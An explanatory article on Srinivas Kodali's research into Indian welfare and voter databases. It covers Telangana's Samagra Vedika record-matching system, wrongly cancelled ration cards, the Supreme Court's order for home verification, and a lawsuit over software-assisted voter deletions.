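# Srinivas Kodali on algorithmic welfare exclusion in India

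## Who Srinivas Kodali is and what they argue about welfare databases

Srinivas Kodali is an independent researcher in Hyderabad, the capital of the south Indian state of Telangana, who studies how Indian governments collect and use data about residents. Kodali works with the Free Software Movement of India, an activist group, and writes for news outlets including The Wire, The News Minute and The Leaflet. Much of the work starts from government records, some already public and others obtained through requests under India's Right to Information (RTI) Act of 2005. Scroll.in reported Kodali's claim that the neighbouring state of Andhra Pradesh had put identity data on 8.9 million rural workers online. In 2024 Kodali wrote three articles for The News Minute on a Telangana police app and the breach of its data. An author note in The Leaflet mentions a lawsuit against the Election Commission over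 the preparation of voter rolls.

Kodali's recurring concern is that Indian states increasingly link databases to decide who gets food, a pension or a vote, while the people affected cannot see what the databases hold about them.

### Ration cards, leakage and Aadhaar

India's 2013 food security law entitles about two-thirds of the population to cheap grain, covering 75% of people in the countryside and 50% in towns, according to *New Contours of the Age-Old Indian Census* by SPRF, a research foundation. A family claims its grain with a ration card, which Telangana calls a food security card. Gangula Kamalakar, then the state's civil supplies minister, told its assembly that 5.3 million families held cards under the national law and that Telangana had issued 3.5 million more of its own, Telangana Today reported. The central government allotted five kilograms of rice per person.

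A targeted welfare scheme can wrongly refuse a benefit to someone entitled to it (an exclusion error) or give one to someone who is not (an inclusion error). The India Forum's *Datafication and the Erosion of Citizenship Rights* (2026) traces how development agencies in the 1990s came to treat inclusion errors as a mark of corruption and tied aid to good governance. "Leakage", meaning grain or money that never reaches the intended person, became the problem to fix. India responded with Aadhaar, a programme launched in 2009 to give every resident a twelve-digit number tied to their fingerprints and iris scans. Its architect, Nandan Nilekani, said in 2017 that welfare schemes had included "lots of ghost and duplicate beneficiaries". Ashoka University now counts more than 1.3 billion Aadhaar enrolments.

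Aadhaar checks only whether the person at the counter is the person on the card, and even that can go wrong. The People's Archive of Rural India described Pathan Mahammad Ali Khan, a vegetable vendor in Andhra Pradesh who linked his Aadhaar number to his ration card as the state required. His name then disappeared from the card in his village, his photograph appeared on a card in a city 250 kilometres away, and he got no rice from October 2016 onward.

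Whether a family qualifies may depend on income, land, a car, a job or who lives in the house. A fingerprint can't establish any of these, so officials have to check other departments' records, which means linking them. The economist Reetika Khera, interviewed for The Reporters' Collective's *Bureaucrat Who Planned Modi Govt's Tracking Database Now Fears A Police State* (2020), suspected that Aadhaar's promoters had used the word "targeting" deceptively. The public understood it as a biometric check that stopped anyone else from taking your ration, but in Khera's account it had always meant linking databases. The India Forum (2025) likewise criticised public debate for focusing on biometrics and leakage while neglecting who decides coverage and how officials update the lists.

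### The National Social Registry files

Kodali's RTI work produced unusually direct evidence of how the Union (national) government wanted to answer those questions. Kodali and a HuffPost India reporter obtained file notes, minutes and letters about a planned National Social Registry. HuffPost India published the stories in March 2020. The Reporters' Collective, a journalism group that hosts them, credits Kodali as the researcher. The reporter did the reporting and most of the interpretation.

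The plan grew out of the Socio-Economic and Caste Census of 2011, which recorded households' incomes, castes and living conditions so that officials could use more than a poverty line to choose beneficiaries. Because a one-off census goes out of date, Manoranjan Kumar, economic adviser at the Ministry of Rural Development, proposed a "dynamic" registry in November 2015 that would update itself from people's Aadhaar transactions. It would detect families falling into poverty as well as those that had done well enough to lose their support. Kumar also reasoned that the registry should include "potential beneficiaries", which meant every household in the country, since almost anyone might someday qualify for some benefit.

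Other agencies then added to it. In 2016 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, asked for a family tree and links to the registers of births, deaths and marriages. In October 2019 one of its officials suggested geo-tagging every home. The Reporters' Collective reported in *Documents Show Modi Govt Building 360 Degree Database To Track Every Indian* (2020) that by then the files described either one searchable database or several joined by Aadhaar number. Either version would cover religion, caste, income, property, education, marital status, employment and disability, and record house moves, job changes and property purchases as they happened. The economist Himanshu, who sat on the expert committee that endorsed a registry in 2016, said it had recommended a common list of eligible families, not a profile of the whole population.

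A list of tax numbers and a list of phone numbers are easy to join if both include each person's Aadhaar number. The obstacle was legal. In July 2017 the authority that runs Aadhaar told the Supreme Court that Aadhaar's design ruled out profiling, although the authority already had a seat on the registry's planning committee. In September 2018 the court restricted the uses of Aadhaar. Within weeks Telangana, which had its own record-linking system called Samagra Vedika, offered to help the Union government profile residents without using Aadhaar, according to The Reporters' Collective's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020). The ministry looked at alternatives, then decided to seek changes to the Aadhaar rules, which let an agency use a person's information only for the purpose for which they had given it. One ministry proposal would have treated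 consent given to one agency as consent to all of them. At the October 2019 meeting the Aadhaar authority said the amendments were "in the pipeline".

The headline's word "building" slightly overstates how far the government had got with the database. The files show that the prime minister approved an update of the 2011 data in March 2018, and that a committee was planning a pilot, with 2021 as the target for the registry. The World Bank had agreed to a $2 million technical assistance grant. It confirmed its involvement to HuffPost India, described it as a limited exchange of knowledge and said it had stressed privacy. The ministry and the Aadhaar authority did not answer questions. The documents are good evidence of what senior officials wanted, but they don't show that a working registry ever removed anyone from a list.

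Kodali's own comment on the files was more about power than mistakes. They warned that, with no law regulating its use of personal data, the government could misuse a live database "in innumerable ways". For example, they said, a ruling party could profile voters and redraw constituencies in its own favour. Nothing in the published files shows anyone planning this.

Kumar, who had proposed the registry, came to share some of the worry. He had wanted it partly because he thought accurate data would stop departments from exaggerating what their rural schemes achieved. In March 2017 he slipped a few sentences into a routine note, asking for privacy protections against a police force and bureaucracy of "crumbling morality". No one replied on the file. After retiring in 2019 he said he would not build the system until the government had improved its data security, its courts and the law on fingerprint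 evidence. He feared that a police officer under pressure to solve a crime might use stored biometrics to implicate someone. His objection carries weight because he drafted the scheme, but the same 2017 note cited the American social security system as a model, so he was objecting to running such a registry under India's institutions as he found them. Like Kodali, he was warning about misuse. Neither man's remarks dealt with the chance that the registry might get a poor family's circumstances wrong.

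India has since passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. Kodali had told Frontline, in an interview about alleged government spying on Twitter users, that a privacy law alone would not help, because the government would keep its national security exceptions and no one was enforcing the right to privacy that the courts had already recognised. The Act also amended Kodali's main tool, the RTI Act, by removing the clause that let officials release personal information in the public interest, as Roy explains in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?*. News publishers have challenged the law, according to Business Standard's *RTI vs privacy* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Supreme Court issued notice on a request to suspend the disputed provisions and listed the case for 17 November. The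 amendment may not matter much for committee minutes like those in the registry files, which contain little personal information, but it probably matters more for anyone asking why particular families lost a benefit.

### Data as government property

Kodali's broader argument appears in a chapter of *Conversations on Data Justice in India*, which Manzar, Sulfath and RA edited in 2023. The book's chapters are articles adapted from interviews and panel discussions, so the phrasing may not always be Kodali's.

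The chapter starts from the premise that the government treats people's data as its own property. It collects the data and decides what categories to use and what counts as helping. To show that these categories have consequences, Kodali gives the example of the urban slum, whose official existence depends on money for rehabilitation: "if there are no funds to allocate, there exists no slum". Another example is Hyderabad, which used AI cameras to spot people without masks and fined them when it could have handed out masks. The fines fell hardest on people who spend their days in the street. Kodali also says that citizens cannot inspect their own Aadhaar data or learn how the authority organises and uses it.

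Kodali contrasts this with credit scoring. Lenders in India can consult CIBIL, a credit bureau, but anyone can also obtain their own CIBIL score, which Kodali grants gives a "semblance" of accountability. Some newer lending companies build their own scores from data they take from people's phones without consent, and borrowers can see neither the data nor the method. The comparison sets a modest standard, since seeing a score does not reveal the formula behind it, and an error still has to be corrected after someone finds it. But a family that could look up its own entry in a welfare database would at least know what to dispute.

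Kodali argues that publishing data in bulk does not solve the problem either. They welcome the rural development ministry's release of data on markets, hospitals and rural roads, but say that most people have neither the computers nor the training to analyse it, and that the government does not release the internal data needed to make sense of it. Kodali does praise some of this technology, namely satellite services for farms and climate prediction, but says the benefit goes to people who own smartphones.

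Kodali favours a collective remedy, arguing that privacy belongs to communities as well as individuals because a database can disadvantage a whole group. Researchers have studied individual cases, but Kodali knows of no large study of how welfare databases affect Dalits (the castes at the bottom of the old hierarchy), tribal communities or Muslims. Kodali's model is the Māori of New Zealand, who are building a trust to collect and control data about themselves. Kodali concedes that Māori have constitutional protection to build on, and that Indian communities would need money and technical help. The chapter does not address a harder difficulty. A food department has to know who lives in a household before it can hand out grain, and someone must settle the dispute when the community's record and the department's disagree.

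Kodali put the case more sharply in a talk for the 14th anniversary of Lamakaan, a cultural venue in Hyderabad. Lamakaan's event notice, *Cybernetic Census and The Politics of Numbers in Digital India*, presents the colonial census as a project of control and describes Telangana and Andhra Pradesh as building a real-time successor to it. ("Cybernetic" refers to steering a system by constant feedback.) Kodali told the audience that digital identity is a way to control populations and regulate access. At an airport that uses DigiYatra, a digital check-in system, whoever runs the system decides who passes. According to The Hindu, Kodali also said that profiles built after Telangana's 2014 household survey, which the police wanted for their own purposes, had been used to cancel ration cards and remove voters from the rolls. The newspaper's short report gives no evidence for this claim.

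Kodali was more tentative about the idea of a permanent census in an article for The Wire. Kodali recalled asking two panellists what they would think if continuous data collection replaced the census, and admitted struggling to imagine how different communities would see it.

### The case for linking records

In the same 2023 book, Abhishek Singh, then head of the government's National e-Governance Division, sets out the official view in a separate chapter that does not answer Kodali directly. Singh begins with people who miss benefits because they never apply, a failure that Kodali's chapter hardly mentions. His division looked at thirteen departments and found 365 welfare schemes, most of them unknown to the citizens they were for. If a birth certificate already shows that a child is of school age, and another record shows that the child's caste group qualifies for a scholarship, the state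 could send the money without waiting for a form. A labourer who completes 100 days on the rural jobs scheme could receive a health insurance card without another poverty survey. A migrant from Orissa working in Punjab could draw part of the family's ration there while the family drew the rest at home.

This has some merit. Bansal (2020), writing during the first Covid lockdown, argued that India needed a common social database because large parts of the population were invisible to the state just when they needed cash. Missing data can exclude people even when no algorithm is involved. India still uses the 2011 census to set the coverage of its food law because the government postponed the census due in 2021. SPRF cites an opposition party's claim that the delay has deprived 14 crore (140 million) people of their entitlement.

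Singh accepts that linked systems will sometimes fail, and compares them to roads. Governments keep building highways despite accidents, but add speed limits and safer cars. For data systems, Singh's equivalents are outside audits and a good grievance procedure, to make the benefits exceed the risks.

Kodali and Singh disagree mainly about who should control linked data, and less about whether it can help. Singh would have the state hold the data and correct mistakes afterwards. Kodali wants people to be able to see and govern the data before anyone acts on it. Kodali's argument about control would apply even if every record were correct, so auditing for errors cannot resolve it. Singh's examples are also all about adding people to welfare lists. Kumar's registry was meant to use the same links to find families who should be removed, where a mistake would take away a benefit someone already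 lives on.

Singh's scheme depends heavily on the grievance procedure, and the evidence on it is discouraging. The India Forum describes maternity payments that fail because of a name mismatch or a wrong bank link. The woman has to get the error corrected, sometimes by travelling to a distant Aadhaar centre late in pregnancy, and officials often do not explain which record caused the rejection. Something like Singh's idea of benefits without applications has also been tried. Shankar Singh, a founder of the Rajasthan workers' organisation MKSS, writes in Manzar and colleagues' collection that his state automatically extended pensions to people who reached the qualifying age if it already held their identity documents. Migrant workers still lost out, he says, because of trouble linking their Aadhaar numbers.

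## How Samagra Vedika matched records and families lost their ration cards

Telangana began checking ration card holders against linked records while the Union government's national registry was still a plan. Posidex Technologies, a private software company, built Samagra Vedika for the Hyderabad police in 2016 to create profiles of people of interest. The state tried the system on the food scheme that year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. Much of what the public knows about it comes from Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation for Al Jazeera. The Reporters' Collective credits the reporting to Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi, not to Kodali.

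### From the police to the food department

Kodali had already written about the police side in February 2017, in The Wire's *Hyderabad's 'Smart Policing' Project Is Simply Mass Surveillance in Disguise*, which examined the tender for the police's Integrated People Information Hub. The tender listed about 109 million records from sources that included the state's 2014 household survey, voter rolls, mobile phone records and ration cards. The police expected to add bank transactions, passports and marriage bureau data. Kodali objected that every department would be able to use the hub, when good security practice gives each user only the records their job requires. Kodali also doubted that the police could keep the hub safe, since an earlier police crime portal had published the names of rape victims.

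Ration cards appear in the article only as one of the police's data sources. According to an update at the top, Hyderabad's police commissioner said at a conference Kodali attended that the project now belonged to the state's IT department. The commissioner and an IT official said the data was now helping to improve services and detect fraud.

While complaining to Telangana's chief electoral officer in 2025 about the use of voters' photographs, Kodali also claimed that the State Resident Data Hub (a database of residents built on the 2014 survey), Samagra Vedika and the police hub belong to one system and can access the same data. The News Minute reported the claim in *'Telangana govt under BRS used electoral roll photos for facial recognition'*.

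Decent evidence supports part of this. Posidex developed both Samagra Vedika, which the state also calls Samagram, and the police hub. In 2020 a HuffPost India reporter watched an official search Samagram for a well-known sportsperson. According to the account that The Reporters' Collective hosts, the search returned 12 linked records within seconds, and the official then opened a family network, a feature reserved for very senior law enforcement officers. So one application apparently served both police and civilian departments, with different permissions. The connection to the Data Hub is less clear, because the Data Hub held Aadhaar numbers, while Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, told the Union government that Samagram linked records without any unique ID. The databases may still exchange data, but a shared origin doesn't prove that a food official and a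 police officer could see the same records.

It is also unclear whether the state keeps permanent profiles. G.T. Venkateshwar Rao, then the state's commissioner of electronic service delivery, told HuffPost India that there was no general profiling and that the software linked records only when someone applied for a benefit or owed the state money. But in December 2025 The Wire reported, based on internal correspondence from 2016 to 2023, that the state had merged data from more than thirty departments into a "golden record" for each resident. South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop 'illegal' unified card plan* (2026) quotes a letter to the chief minister in which two campaign groups cited that report. The question matters for errors as well as privacy, because a wrong entry in a permanent profile could affect both a family's food rations and its pension.

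Kodali has written little about the cancelled ration cards, and their comments on the system mostly concern who can access the profiles. After a breach of a police app, Kodali warned that whoever had its data could reach the full profile "of anyone in Telangana", as *Telangana police data leaked again; sensitive info of cops, citizens sold online* reported. The evidence on how families lost their food comes from the Al Jazeera reporters, court records and S.Q. Masood, an activist with the Hyderabad non-profit ASEEM.

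### How a stranger's car ends up on a family's record

Telangana issues a food security card to the oldest woman in a family that earns less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a town (roughly $1,800 and $2,400). The family can't own a four-wheeled vehicle, and no member may hold a regular public or private job or own a business such as a shop or rice mill.

The departments that hold this information record names and addresses differently, so a program that joined records only when the spelling matched exactly would miss many real matches. Samagra Vedika uses entity resolution, which Amnesty International describes in a technical explainer on the system. Software of this kind cleans the data and sorts it into groups of records that might match, because comparing every possible pair would take too long. (Telangana had more than 380 million records available.) Within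 each group, it compares records in pairs and scores how likely each pair is to describe the same person. It then combines the pairs that score high enough into clusters, each representing one person. A presentation Telangana made to the World Bank suggests that it compares names, addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and fathers' names, though some databases lack some of these fields. Amnesty never saw the code, so its account covers the general technique and not Telangana's exact version.

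When an official raises a query about a claimant, the software looks for records that match closely enough. If one of those records breaks an eligibility rule, as a car registration would, the software tags the claimant as ineligible, and the official then decides. The state still required physical verification, and officials could overrule the tag if they supplied reasons and evidence. Agreeing with the tag required neither, which probably made it the easier choice.

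Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, lives with 12 relatives in a three-room house in a Hyderabad slum and peels garlic for a local business. The state cancelled her ration card in 2016 and left her renewal application undecided until 2021, then rejected it because the family supposedly owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, who had pulled a rickshaw, was then dying of mouth cancer. The car belonged to a man called Syed Hyder Ali. The software had evidently scored the two men's records as similar enough to belong to one person, although nobody outside the government knows which fields it compared or how closely they matched.

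ASEEM helped Bee find the car's registration number and trace its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong, but then told her that her family earned too much. The reporters found that this was also untrue. "If the officials came to my house, perhaps they would also see that," she told the reporters, but nobody had visited. Her case is strong evidence that a false match led to the 2021 rejection. It is weaker evidence about the original cancellation in 2016, for which the investigation gives no reason.

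The rules cover the whole family, so every extra relative or database adds another chance of a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the software attaches a stranger's disqualifying record to someone once in every 1,000 checks. Checking a family of six against four databases takes 24 checks, so if the errors are independent, about 2.4% of such families would get a false tag.

### Why catching more fraud tends to mean more false matches

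Somebody has to choose how high a score two records need to count as one person. A strict threshold keeps Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali separate, but it also separates the two records of a car owner whose name the transport office and the food department spelled differently, so that owner keeps a ration card they shouldn't have. A looser threshold catches the car owner but makes it more likely that the rickshaw puller is matched with someone else's car. Better data or software could reduce both errors, but with the same data and software, moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

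David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, argued in the Pulitzer Center investigation that governments have a financial reason to choose the looser setting, because they have to show that the system finds enough ineligible people to pay for itself. Engineers often set a threshold by assigning a cost to each kind of error and minimising the total. If the state counts a ration wrongly given as a loss, and a ration wrongly refused as nothing or even as a saving, the threshold with the lowest total cost will be a loose one.

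Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Posidex promises on its website that the product can save a state a few billion rupees a year. Amnesty International notes that Telangana's presentation to the World Bank opened with the money saved from leakage and mentioned false accusations of fraud much later. But this shows how officials promoted the system, and no outsider has seen the threshold they chose. Ranjan dismissed the concerns as "misgivings" and said Telangana was trying to reduce both inclusion and exclusion errors, as every state does. Rao made a similar point in 2020, saying that car owners were drawing subsidised grain while eligible people went without.

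The state's published accuracy figures are too incomplete to settle the matter. In a 2019 speech, Ranjan said that the system could produce a person's digital footprint from a name alone with about 96% accuracy. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), he said it filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. The second figure doesn't measure false matches, and a program that rejected every applicant would score 100% on it.

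The state has also said that it links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of those errors. This is the right kind of error to measure, but if that rate applied to a list of 1.9 million cancelled cards, it would mean up to 95,000 families before corrections.

### Attempts to look inside

The reporters asked the state's IT department for the source code and data formats under the RTI Act. The department refused, saying that the company had "rights over" them. The Act protects trade secrets but requires officials to release them when the larger public interest warrants it. Amnesty points out that the department never considered whether it did. Posidex declined the reporters' interview request and did not reply to Amnesty. Masood told South First that the civil supplies department had sent him to the IT department, and that he got no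 satisfactory answer when he visited the vendor to ask how accurate the software was.

After the refusal, Amnesty and independent researchers planned to test EntityMatch, a general-purpose product that Posidex sells and on which Samagra Vedika is based. They would feed it invented welfare records, vary the records in controlled ways and examine the results. They wanted to know how well it found true duplicates, whether it dropped eligible families arbitrarily, and whether its mistakes fell more heavily on particular groups. They learned how the state structured its data from RTI replies that journalists had already obtained, so they could make the invented records realistic. After a year they gave up, mainly because access to the product cost too much.

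So the audit produced no error rate. Even if it had succeeded, it would have tested the off-the-shelf product, not the version and threshold that Telangana uses. In its explainer, Amnesty also takes its cases from the Al Jazeera reporting and thanks Joshi, one of the reporters, for the work behind it, so the explainer isn't independent confirmation that families lost food. It is useful for explaining how the error can happen and why outsiders can't measure it. In Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024), Nolan blames this partly on outsourcing, which lets both the company and the government "escape accountability".

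On accountability, Ranjan told the reporters that the old system had been worse because checks in person depended on officials' discretion and were opaque and open to corruption, whereas Samagra Vedika was "transparent and accountable". The complaint about the old system is believable, since local officials who can grant or refuse food have power over poor people, and a rule applied from records could reduce that power. But it is hard to call a system transparent when the state won't release its code or its test results. Ranjan also said that several departments had checked the system on samples in different places and found it very accurate, and that field visits improved it further. The government has not published those checks, so outsiders can't see how the departments chose the samples or what they counted as a mistake.

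Masood thought the change had made things worse for people with a complaint. Before, they could go to a local official and get an answer, but now, he said, "the officials just don't know".

### The Supreme Court orders home visits

Masood challenged the cancellations in the Telangana High Court through public interest litigation. The court dismissed the case in March 2021, saying it could grant no relief because the government had lifted the Covid lockdown. He appealed, and on 27 April 2022 two judges of the Supreme Court of India called that dismissal "cryptic". In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), they ordered the state to carry out field verification of every card it had cancelled under directives that the Union government issued in 2016. They told it to consider complaints from card holders without undue delay. They also ordered the chief secretary, the state's top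 civil servant, to explain in an affidavit what field checks, if any, the state had done before cancelling the cards.

The judges were blunter in the hearing, where they reminded the state that the case concerned people who depend on rations and was "not a luxury litigation", as Chowdhury (2022) reported in *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'*. Masood's lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, argued that the state had relied on a computer algorithm and given families no chance to be heard, according to The News Minute. The order doesn't mention an algorithm or rule on whether Telangana may use one. The court objected to cancelling cards without checking first, which would be just as wrong if clerks had drawn up the list by hand.

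It is also somewhat unclear who was responsible for the list. The court traced the cancellations to the Union government's directives. In a reply to parliament, the Union Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution said that finding ineligible cards is each state's job, and that the ministry had advised the states to verify properly.

### What the re-verification figures can tell us

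Sources differ on how many cards were cancelled. The Pulitzer Center investigation reports that the state cancelled more than 1.86 million cards from 2014 to 2019, and that it rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The Supreme Court used a figure of 1.9 million. Reports of the same hearing give 2.1 million in Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* and nearly 2.2 million in Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court seeks report from Telangana Chief Secretary*.

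After the order, 491,899 families applied for re-verification. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 of these applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The investigation concluded that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, and that the true margin of error was therefore much higher than the official 5%.

The 15,471 approvals are serious evidence because they come from the government's own checks and each represents a household. But the 7.5% approval rate covers only people who applied and whose cases the state had finished. The error rate for all 1.9 million cancellations could be higher or lower. Families who knew they were eligible had more reason to apply, which would raise the rate among applicants. But some wrongly excluded families had surely moved, died or given up, and officials could refuse an eligible family a second time, as they did with Bismillah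 Bee. Circumstances also change in six years, so a family that qualified in 2022 may not have qualified when it lost its card.

If the 15,471 were the only mistakes, the error rate would be about 0.8% of all cancellations. If the 7.5% rate applied to all cancellations, about 140,000 families would have wrongly lost their cards. The true number could be higher if the re-verification was poor, and there is some reason to worry about its quality. *Cancelled ration cards from 2016 to be reverified* reported that Hyderabad's civil supplies office had planned to re-check about 163,000 cards in 15 days, or more than 10,000 a day. The official in charge expected rain to slow the work.

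Samagra Vedika cannot account for every cancellation. The count starts in 2014, two years before the system existed, and in 2016 it was only a pilot in the food scheme. The state told the court that it had weighed 17 parameters. Gonsalves also blamed wrongly entered Aadhaar numbers, which are a different problem from matching names. According to The News Minute's *Telangana govt to issue new ration cards to all eligible families*, the civil supplies minister said that the state had revoked 246,000 cards after people returned to Andhra Pradesh when the two states separated. The Hyderabad official, however, gave cars and large property tax payments as the reasons for rejections there. A false match can attach such records to the wrong family, and Masood said the software merged people who shared a name and a neighbourhood.

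For the same reason, the 7.5% does not directly refute the state's figure of under 5%, which describes how often the state attaches a car or house to the wrong person. The re-verification counted families who turned out to be eligible, whatever had gone wrong. The approvals do refute Ranjan's remark to South First that Al Jazeera had found "a single case" of a genuine applicant losing out. Masood's petition lists about ten such cases, and the reporters visited three of those families and confirmed that the system had tagged them wrongly.

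Later counts are incomplete. Parasa (2024), in a fact-check for Logically Facts, cites press reports that the state had cancelled 95,040 cards in Medchal district in 2016 and restored about 983 after verification. If both numbers refer to the district, as seems likely, about 1% of the cancelled cards were restored. That is close to the lower end of the statewide range, but again it doesn't account for how many families applied. Masood said in January 2024 that the chief secretary had told the Supreme Court that about a million people had reapplied. This doesn't prove, as he claimed, that the technology had failed, because ineligible families can reapply too. It does suggest that the July 2022 figures came from an early stage of the process.

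### Winning an appeal without getting a card

The court had ordered the state to check every cancelled card, but the figures made public cover only families who applied. In practice, much of the burden of proof stayed with people who had already lost their rations.

Maher Bee won in court but did not immediately get a ration card. She lives in a rented flat in Hyderabad with her husband and five children. In 2021 the state rejected the family's 2018 application for possessing a four-wheeler, though polio had left her husband unable to drive. She told the reporters that the family paid ten rupees a kilogram for rice instead of three, buying it from dealers who had siphoned it from the scheme that refused her. Samagra Vedika checks who is eligible, so it does not stop dealers from stealing grain. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court declared her eligible for a card whenever the government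 next issued new ones.

Many people waited a long time. About 1.8 million applications were pending in December 2024, and in February 2025 the chief minister was still telling officials to issue the new cards. *28 lakh new ration card applications filed this year* (Murthy, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the state had received more than 2.8 million applications that year and approved over 360,000 cards. South First had reported in January 2024 that the state would screen new applicants with the same software. *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* describes how the civil supplies department later also sent teams door to door to check vehicles, electricity bills and other things.

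In August 2026 the chief minister launched smart ration cards for 10.5 million families, according to Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026), up from about nine million cards in late 2024. Some of the families who lost their cards after 2016 are presumably among them, but the total doesn't show how many. A month earlier the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, and Masood's ASEEM wrote to the chief minister to oppose a planned card that would combine each resident's welfare records. They also asked the state to audit Samagra Vedika, stop using it until a law governs it, and carry out the field verification that the Supreme Court had ordered four years before.

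## Kodali's lawsuit over the software used to delete voters

Telangana's High Court ended Kodali's case against the Election Commission of India, the national body that runs elections, six days before the Supreme Court ordered the state to re-check its cancelled ration cards. Kodali's case concerned voting, but in it he asked the court to make officials publish an algorithm, and the records involved were much the same as in the ration card cancellations. To clean up the electoral roll in 2015, officials had matched voters against the State Resident Data Hub and ration card data.

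### How the 2015 clean-up worked

In March 2015 the Commission began the National Electoral Rolls Purification and Authentication Programme to attach an Aadhaar number to every voter's entry. If two entries had the same number, one was probably a duplicate.

The Hindu quoted a description of the method that Kodali obtained through an RTI request. The office of the state's chief electoral officer fed the voter database into the Data Hub's software. The software compared each entry with Aadhaar, ration card and other departmental records of adults, and added an Aadhaar number if the details matched. If less than 50% matched, it added no number, and according to the reply a booth-level officer (the local official who looks after the roll for one polling station) went door to door. Kodali wrote in *Disenfranchised by Aadhaar* (The Leaflet, 2019) that the hub also produced a list of potential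 duplicates, which went to the electoral registration officers. Only these officers can legally remove a name, and they must first send the voter a notice and allow 15 days for a reply.

The Commission also said it compared names using techniques including Soundex and Levenshtein distance. Soundex gives names that sound alike in English the same code, so "Syed" and "Said" match. Levenshtein distance counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into another, which is two for this pair. Like Samagra Vedika's matching, both techniques can also match different people with similar names, so the notice and the home visit are essential.

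The Reporters' Collective reported that in 2025 Telangana's chief electoral officer confirmed this part of Kodali's account, telling the Commission that the matching had run on the Data Hub with its approval.

### What the RTI requests showed

The most damaging document Kodali obtained is an August 2015 letter from Bhanwar Lal, then chief electoral officer of Telangana and Andhra Pradesh. Lal told the Commission that progress in Hyderabad was poor and that door-to-door verification there had "not been conducted properly". Many residents had complained that no officer had visited, although Lal had heard no such complaint from the state's nine other districts. He also complained that a religious festival had kept almost all government employees busy for about 20 days. Three days after the letter, the Supreme Court halted the collection of Aadhaar numbers. By then, Kodali wrote, officials had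 removed about 800,000 voters in Hyderabad.

Kodali concluded that the registration officers had done no verification and had deleted everyone on the hub's list. The letter doesn't fully support this, since Lal described bad checks in one city. There is some other evidence that verification failed. The News Minute's *Democracy at stake* quoted Marri Shashidhar Reddy, an opposition politician, who said he had found 22,000 undelivered notices in a municipal office. The reporters also met many voters who had been removed from the roll, none of whom had received a notice.

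Sources disagree about how many names officials removed. Kodali's petition put the number at 2.7 million in Telangana, while *Deletion of 30 lakh voter names in Telangana* (Kapoor, 2019) gave a figure of more than 3 million from an RTI reply. In The Leaflet, Kodali wrote that officials had removed 4.15 million names and added 1.72 million by August 2015. Some of these figures probably measure different things. The numbers in Kodali's article give a net loss of 2.43 million names, almost exactly how much the roll shrank between the start of 2015 and the 2016 revision, according to totals in The Hindu. Between the start of 2015 and the start of 2018, the roll shrank by 3.11 million. That may be the source of the "more than 3 million", but if so, the figure includes over two years after the programme stopped. The petition's 2.7 million matches neither decrease.

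These figures don't show how many deletions were mistakes, because voters die, move away and are sometimes listed twice. Officials said that many had left for Andhra Pradesh after the two states separated. Deccan Chronicle's *Plea in Hyderabad High Court questions fall in voter numbers* reported Kodali's reply that one state's roll should then have grown, but both had shrunk. His reply weakens the official explanation but doesn't rule it out, because by his own account officials were also deleting 1.9 million names in Andhra Pradesh, which could have hidden an inflow of migrants.

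Rajat Kumar, who was chief electoral officer by 2019, offered a different defence. According to The Wire, he said that most deletions must have been genuine because perhaps less than 5% of the deleted voters had enrolled again. But people who don't know they are off the roll have no reason to re-enrol, and some found out only when they tried to vote in December 2018.

### The petition and the Commission's reply

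Kodali filed the case in November 2018 as public interest litigation, which lets someone sue on behalf of others. They asked the High Court to:

- declare the Commission's use of undisclosed software to prepare voter rolls unlawful
- make it publish the algorithm and the source code
- make it release a log with the date and time of each deletion
- order a forensic audit of the software, which Kodali said the Commission had put on an insecure file server

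Kodali argued that parliament had given registration officers the job of revising the roll, and that no law let software do it instead.

The Commission denied this. It called the software a database system and "not a decision making system", according to Sharma's (2022) summary in *Srinivas Kodali vs The Election Commission Of India*. It said the software showed registration officers a list of "Demographically Similar Entries", and that the officers then followed the legal procedure. The Commission called the claim that officers had skipped this procedure "imaginative" and said that Kodali had named no specific cases, according to The News Minute's *EC deleted voter data in Telugu states based on a software algorithm*.

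The Commission also said that the software contained no algorithm that could make a decision by itself. This does not necessarily contradict the RTI reply, which named several algorithms, because a program can use Soundex to find similar names without having the power to delete them. A bigger weakness is that the Commission was describing ERO-Net here, the system to which the states had since moved their rolls, and said little about what the Data Hub had done in 2015.

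On 21 April 2022 two judges disposed of the case. They held that Kodali had no documentary proof of large-scale deletions, and remarked that "much water has flown down the Ganges" since 2018. They added that deleted voters could apply to be put back on the rolls, and could now do so online. Their order doesn't mention the Data Hub or Lal's letter, or decide whether voters may see the code.

Kodali appealed to the Supreme Court of India in *Srinivas Kodali versus The Election Commission of India* (2022). The court issued notice that December, which asks the other side to respond but does not decide any of the issues. According to LawStreet, one question in the appeal was whether voters have a right to an electronic audit trail of changes to the roll.

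### When a flag becomes a decision

The Commission's distinction between assisting and deciding is reasonable. An official who looks at each flag, has information of their own and can easily reject it is making the decision, but if they lack the time or information to disagree, the software in practice determines the outcome, even if an official signs the form. How often officials overrule the software is a useful measure of whether it only assists them.

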